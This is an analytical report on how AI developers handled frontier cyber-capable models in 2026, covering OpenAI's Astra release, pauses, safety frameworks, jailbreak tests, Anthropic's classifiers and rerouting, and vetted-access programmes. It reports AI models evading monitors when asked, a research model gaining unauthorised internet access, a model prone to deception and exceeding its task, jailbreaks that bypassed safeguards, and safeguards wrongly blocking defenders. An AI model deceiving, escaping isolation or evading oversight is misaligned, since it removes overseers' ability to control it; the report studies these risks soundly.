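The broadest test simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind OpenAI's staff give to models. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This result is less impressive than zero, but it is probably more informative because the tasks were closer to everyday use and were not built around one known incident.

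OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. The argument for safety therefore has to rely more on Astra's good conduct.

Evidence about conduct can also change quickly. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, saying it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Revising tests is normal and usually a good sign, but it means that some launch results came from tests that OpenAI soon replaced. AISI's less favourable finding about supply-chain attacks also came after the release.

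### The second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and fixed the problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This was a little shorter than the summer pause, but it covered evaluation as well as training.

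The August measures had left a gap. But OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem this time, whereas in July Hugging Face had noticed the intruder first. OpenAI's halt was also much broader this time, although the incident was much smaller. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its task in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

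This case is good evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a release. OpenAI released the first Astra despite its Critical rating because it thought the model behaved well enough. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, not its hacking skill. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026), a journalist at the newsletter Transformer, agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

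### The rules of November 2026

On 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company set out how its precautions change as a model moves towards release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main measures |
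|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI relies most on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm at that stage. It gives three reasons for its strict research controls. The models have not finished their safety training or passed the reviews for release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than in ordinary use, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. And training involves too many actions for people to check one by one.

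Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. If staff order a research job to stop, a central system can halt the model's output within 35 seconds.

Isolation offers less protection once staff start using a model for real work. The model may then have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and may help write software that the company's security depends on. OpenAI describes the start of internal use as a major change in risk, so it first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

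OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board's safety committee. This improves on a process that concentrates on release, because the company's worst known incidents happened during research. However, the company still makes the final judgement itself.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

In 2025, the LessWrong critique pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models, because the framework left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the revision was under way, and two weeks later the company rated Astra Critical under the old text.

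The missing standard mattered because the instruction to halt, read strictly, required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model needs. Fortune also read the instruction as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI instead stopped the work that fell short of its new security requirements and let some of the rest continue.

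OpenAI's practice is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. Its framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. Both facts weaken a defence that OpenAI could argue, which is that the instruction applies only to models that have actually reached the threshold, and that on 7 August it only suspected a Critical rating.

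A better defence is that OpenAI had already specified a standard by 7 August, since it could tell which work met the new requirements and which did not. The framework makes the halt depend on specifying a standard, but doesn't require the company to publish it or get outside approval. This defence may well be correct, but it means the instruction requires little, because a company could end a halt on the day it began by writing a standard that some of its work already met.

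OpenAI did more than that, keeping its largest run on hold for weeks at what it described as great cost. A looser reading of its own rules would probably have let the run continue. The framework seems to have influenced the company's behaviour without fully determining it.

### Was the evidence strong enough for release?

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra. It had strengthened the safeguards against misuse and restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first. Astra was much more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope, and monitoring would provide a second layer of protection. OpenAI also believed that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and Astra's were stronger. It wanted defenders to use the model to find flaws before attackers did.

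Together, these are reasonable grounds for a limited release. Keeping Astra inside the company would have reduced the risk of misuse but not removed the risk from the model's own actions, because the company's researchers would have kept using it.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with Sol. A more capable model has to behave better than its predecessor merely to keep the risk the same. Suppose that Astra takes harmful actions half as often as Sol but does three times as much damage each time. The expected harm, relative to Sol's, is

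0.5 × 3 = 1.5,

so it rises by half even though the model behaves better. The factor of three is invented, and OpenAI's additional safeguards could easily outweigh the increase. But "better aligned than the last model" is not enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is almost exactly the wording of its framework. The LessWrong critique had objected that this phrase doesn't specify how confident the company must be or how much risk it can accept. The Astra decision did not settle either point. By the time of release, OpenAI had answered much of the complaint about unspecified measures, but an outsider still couldn't tell what result would have led it to withhold the model.

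Another objection in the critique is that tests of behaviour may not be able to show that a model is safe, because a model might cause harm so rarely that it never does so in testing. This somewhat weakens the zero result in the off-limits test, but the same objection would apply to almost any model, and OpenAI did not rely on behaviour alone. The tests are better at finding an unsafe model than at proving that a model is safe, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of using them to find an unsafe one.

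Another criticism was that the advisers and the board would probably not stop the leadership if they disagreed with it. No public case has yet tested this. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but no published account suggests that the leadership wanted to release it and was overruled. Doubts about the company's internal checks grew in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

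### Safety cases

A safety case could make decisions like this one easier to examine. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers in other safety-critical industries already write them. Unlike an ordinary test report, a safety case must give positive reasons to believe that the system is safe, not just show a lack of evidence of danger.

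AI companies are already familiar with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage developers to produce and share them, and support outside organisations that could help. Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

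On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

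A simple safety case for a training run might claim that a severe attack requires three failures: the model attempts one, monitoring misses it, and isolation fails to contain it. Suppose that each has a 10% chance over the course of the run. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

But a model that is good enough to escape notice may also be better at getting past isolation. If isolation fails half the time when monitoring has already failed, the chance becomes

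0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200.

The risk is five times higher, although the other two numbers are unchanged. Real estimates would be much less certain than these invented ones. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see that it depends on independence, which a list of safeguards would not reveal, and ask for evidence.

A safety case also needs a stated limit on acceptable risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance might be acceptable for an incident that costs a few million dollars, but not for one that kills thousands of people. If the developer decides for itself whether the remaining risk is small enough, the objection to "sufficiently minimize" still applies, however good its safety case is.

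OpenAI now wants other developers to accept a similar burden of proof. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposed series of shared thresholds. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed exactly where it should be set or what a developer would have to do to pass.

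## How are people stopped from using a released model for attacks?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, block much of what gets past the refusals, restrict accounts that look risky, search past traffic for misuse, and keep testing their own safeguards. Anthropic also passes many cyber requests from its strongest public model to a weaker one. These safeguards make misuse harder, but skilled testers still get around some of them. The safeguards also regularly block people trying to protect their own systems.

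### What each layer is for

Refusal training changes the model itself and is meant to stop the simplest kind of misuse, in which someone asks for help with an attack and the model gives it. But a model usually can't check whether a user has permission to test a system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that this model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Anthropic's Opus 5 does.

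Classifiers are meant to block misuse when someone talks the model into helping. Anthropic's classifiers work in two stages. A detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged conversations, which presumably saves a lot of computing power, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers mainly on long agentic tasks, because these make widespread abuse possible. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations.

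Some requests look harmless until the company knows who is making them, so OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity. Anthropic says it is starting to use signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce wrongful blocks on its Opus models. Both companies have little information for judging a new account.

Later detection is meant to catch attacks that nobody recognised at the time, such as those spread over many requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it won't train models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. The drawback of later detection is that it works after the fact. For example, Anthropic banned the criminal behind the 2025 extortion campaign only after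 the attacks.

Developers keep testing the other layers for failures. OpenAI reruns every jailbreak it has found to check that the fixes still work, and uses automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks. It also has a team on call around the clock to deal with new findings. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks and was setting up similar round-the-clock cover in June.

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It says it aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The classifiers therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as Anthropic quickly detects the jailbreaks they miss.

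### How Fable passes requests to a weaker model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of defenders because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. Two months later it released a successor in two forms. It gave the same group Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5, which had strict classifiers, to everyone.

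When those classifiers flag a cyber request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. The user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus.

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are trained to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
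| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

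The blocks in the bottom two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets the classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks move the line between blocked and allowed requests only slightly, so with a wide margin, the requests they unblock are harmless anyway.

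Anthropic relaxed its restrictions in September. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocks users from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, still passes some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that this version and the two before it send requests for offensive techniques, such as building exploits or malware, to Opus 4.8. The company warns that people doing even routine security work should expect this often. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up switching themselves, and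 until they do, a flagged request stops.

Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also pass flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic seems to think these newer models' cyber abilities also need some safeguards.

The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber ability tests of Fable 5.1, so its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8. This is useful, but it only means that the new model adds nothing to what an older one already offered. When Fable 5 came out, CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 has impressive, though not unique, dual-use cyber abilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, however, and may also refuse the request.

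Rerouting also makes a mistaken block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This is probably part of why Anthropic was willing to set such a wide safety margin.

### How well the safeguards hold up

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product. Adding a classifier that stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts would reduce Astra's 8.5% failure rate to about 0.4%, if the model and classifier failed independently.

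The gap between the two models is also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set to get past its existing GPT models, so it expected Sol to score badly. Prompts designed specifically against Astra would probably work better on it. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one model's prompts.

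A real attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance that Astra would refuse ten in a row would be

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41,

so at least one attempt would succeed 59% of the time. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and repeated attempts are rarely independent. OpenAI has a second test that is closer to this situation. Automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

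The most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and not just one answer. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours. MLex (2025) reported that every model AISI had tested by December 2025 could still be jailbroken, although this took much longer than it once had.

The results for Fable 5 were better. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a programme that paid for discoveries, and found none. One of Anthropic's partners tried single-message harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Hours of testing are hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing, because a few days of work by specialists may be a harder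 test than months by less experienced people.

A much bigger dispute over Fable 5's safeguards began three days after the model's release. Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

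Anthropic argued that the government had overestimated the danger. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached any ability that only Fable had. This is a fair argument about how much harm the jailbreak could have done, but the classifiers had still failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block.

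Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops this technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. The company says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Part of the problem in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

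Anthropic's draft measures each jailbreak against the tools available at the time. The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding which reports need an urgent response, but a jailbreak can then be rated less serious just because other models have become more dangerous. The claim that Fable adds nothing beyond Opus 4.8 has the same weakness. Google's cyber threshold avoids it by using a fixed baseline.

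By September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 at the highest severity level, and it described bypassing the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. Its classifiers also caught every harmful example in a test of their topic coverage. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on the release, adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. If so, rerouting worked as intended by limiting the attackers to that model's abilities. But Opus 4.8 still helped them, so it needs strong safeguards too.

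### Why most of the people blocked are innocent

Attackers are a tiny minority of users, so even an accurate detector mostly stops innocent people. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- It catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious requests and misses five.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

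About 1,000 of the 1,095 flags, or 91%, are false, so a developer that banned every flagged user would mostly ban legitimate customers. The detector is still useful, because a flagged request is almost 900 times as likely to be malicious as an average one.

The false flags also mostly affect people who work in security, because their requests look most like an attacker's. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes everyone who uses the model to write emails or analyse spreadsheets, so a penetration tester can learn little from it about how often the safeguards would trigger in their own work.

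Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers are wrong more often than its classifiers for biology, for copying the model's abilities and for AI development. Anthropic charges customers for requests that those three block before the model answers, and says these are the areas where it makes the fewest mistakes. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that point.

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. The Context (2026) quotes Matt Suiche, of the security start-up Tolmo, as saying that a request to "write secure code" was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model. He thought the filter was reacting to keywords. The system Anthropic later described for Fable 5.1 is more sophisticated than a keyword filter, but a user who gets a worse answer to a harmless question can't tell which part of the system went wrong.

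Cyber safeguards can also hinder people who don't work in security. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar effect for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, another test for agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was only 17.6% on those its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. If the overall rate of 22.0% is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the maximum share of sessions that Anthropic had given. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a benchmark contains harder and more technical work than an average session, and the safeguards also cover biology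 and other subjects.

### When the defender is refused

In the clearest example of safeguards hindering defenders, commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face with forensic work when it investigated an intrusion into its systems.

A request to explain the records of a break-in can look a lot like a request to repeat the attack, because the records contain the attacker's own commands and code. Anthropic says that its checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files, and that material the user did not write can trigger a block. But Anthropic classes both analysing logs and responding to a break-in as benign, so blocking them would be an error.

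The safeguards also did not stop the agents' attack, because OpenAI had relaxed them for the test. The people investigating the agents still faced the usual restrictions.

Developers acknowledge that their safeguards hinder defenders. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned of interference with defensive work, long tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, and promised to adjust its checks over time. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive work, including incident response, than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5.

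*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust as before.

Both claims can be true. In the illustration above, a 60% cut would reduce the 1,095 flags to 438. If the detector still caught the same 95 malicious requests, false flags would fall from about 1,000 to 343. More than three quarters of all flags would still be false, but defenders would notice a big improvement.

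However, the number of blocks is not evidence of robustness. If the same detector stopped catching malicious requests altogether, its total would fall by only 9%, and someone who saw only the total could easily mistake the drop for a small improvement in accuracy. Anthropic therefore has to support its claim about robustness with separate tests in which people try to get past the safeguards.

Developers also offer less restricted versions to approved defenders. This helps security teams that have already applied, but a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to wait for approval.

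## Who is given the full cyber abilities, and how are they chosen?

Developers give the full cyber abilities mostly to security teams that have applied and passed a check on who they are and what they want the model for. Some governments, makers of widely used software and individual researchers also qualify. Restricting stronger cyber abilities to users who pass such a check is called vetted access, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run programmes of this kind.

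### How OpenAI approves a user

In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, while Daybreak Red is for authorised test attacks and advanced research into security flaws.

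Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills, the defensive tasks they plan and the account they will use. According to OpenAI's published rules, the company also considers the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

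After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and users generally have to select it for their requests. They may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI monitors what they do and keeps some safeguards on, even for Red.

The Red tier unlocks far more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Red, completed 95%. Blue removes the separate filters that often block defenders, but the model itself still refuses most requests that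 look like an attack.

OpenAI requires a higher tier for its strongest models. In September, it said a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Blue users. By the end of November, OpenAI generally gave these abilities only to Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval, although it was adding testers. GPT-6.2 Astra requires the Red tier itself.

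Organisations need separate approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, which came out on 5 November 2026, and OpenAI also verifies their security set-up. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that a small group of Red customers got the model first and that OpenAI planned to add the rest over the following weeks.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Its researchers used the new model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for less than a fifth as many.

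### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with far fewer users. In early April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40 and contrasted it with OpenAI's broader approach.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partner organisations, based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

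Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may have come from a more thorough search.

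The total of 10,000 may be too high. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Anthropic didn't say how many of the flaws its partners found had gone through a similar check.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was much more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't document. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but this means outsiders can't check much of the total.

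### Fable for everyone, Mythos for a few

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strict cyber safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5, which does not have them, to Glasswing users. This lets Anthropic sell one model widely while restricting the most dangerous abilities. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that Mythos 5 was comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview and cost substantially less.

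The public release came a week after Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic may have been close to finishing its safeguards at the time.

Anthropic later let more organisations apply. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, describes three tiers that replaced both Glasswing and a separate, earlier programme that relaxed the safeguards on other Claude models. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and future models. At higher tiers, Anthropic blocks fewer requests and applies stricter checks. In OpenAI's system, by contrast, the tier also determines which models a user can get.

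Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Users in the lowest tier have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys, the codes that let a program connect without a person logging in.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page on a software listing site, says that the model costs the same as Fable 5.2 and that large business customers can also use it through Anthropic's Claude Security product. A small company that can afford Fable could therefore afford Mythos, but may still have trouble getting approval.

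### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its programme on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access to Google's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google gave participants Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails on 1 October, before developers, businesses and consumers could use the model at all.

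Google says Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). At the end of October, Google also gave Gemini 4 Carbon to Fairwind defenders first.

| Programme or tier | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Defensive work |
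| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few exceptions | Authorised test attacks and advanced research |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | Finding flaws and building exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Applicants who pass the strictest checks | Work that needs the fewest blocks |
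| Google, Fairwind | Governments and trusted partners | Cyber defence |

### The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government also helped decide who could use a new model. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios relied on an unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the main point the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which says the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

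Around 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios described the partners as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The limit applied to the whole model, including its use for ordinary office work.

Axios' source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical, so its own framework would have allowed a wide release with safeguards.

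The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration had approved the release: "No such permission is required or granted." An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

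The limit was formally voluntary, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models that barred even the foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become the long-term default.

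### Why give defenders a head start?

The main argument is that finding a flaw now takes much less time than fixing it. Maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, attackers can use many flaws before the fixes are in place.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also describes a limited "defender's window" before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. The first rival model arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast for the wider industry. Less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as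 much text.

A head start is worth much less if the fixes come slowly. Suppose, as an illustration, that defenders use a model to find 80 serious flaws in a program. Maintainers fix 60, and 70% of users install the fixes. When attackers get an equally good model, the average user is exposed to

20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38

of those flaws instead of 80. If maintainers fix only 11, the figure is

69 + 0.3 × 11 ≈ 72,

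so the head start has achieved little. Even 38 may be too many, because a single flaw is sometimes enough.

The early results for open-source software were closer to the second case. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes, but also that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. More access to the model would not solve that problem unless it also helped people check and fix flaws faster.

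Defenders may also need a new head start with each stronger model. Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox when GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious ones. Some of these may have been in newer code, but one round of scanning evidently doesn't keep a program safe for long.

### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The Glasswing programme then had about 200 partners. Even if only 200,000 needed the tools, the programme would have reached about one in a thousand of them.

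O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access mostly protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the independent open-source maintainers whose software those companies rely on remain exposed. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals can't apply for, but less convincing for the lower tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which accept individuals.

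Anthropic's main reply is that one organisation's fixes can protect many others. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library, affected software on billions of devices, including many whose owners are not part of Glasswing. Poorer countries benefit from such fixes too, if their devices still receive updates. But software that a ministry or hospital commissioned for its own use is unlikely to get the same attention.

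There is less public evidence about which countries have direct access. Anthropic said the organisations it added in June were based in more than 15 countries, most of them provided critical infrastructure to many other countries, and it planned to expand access much further. The Korean summary says Mythos 5.1 was then open only to certain verified US organisations until October, perhaps because of the earlier export controls. In November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5.2 for US public-sector teams.

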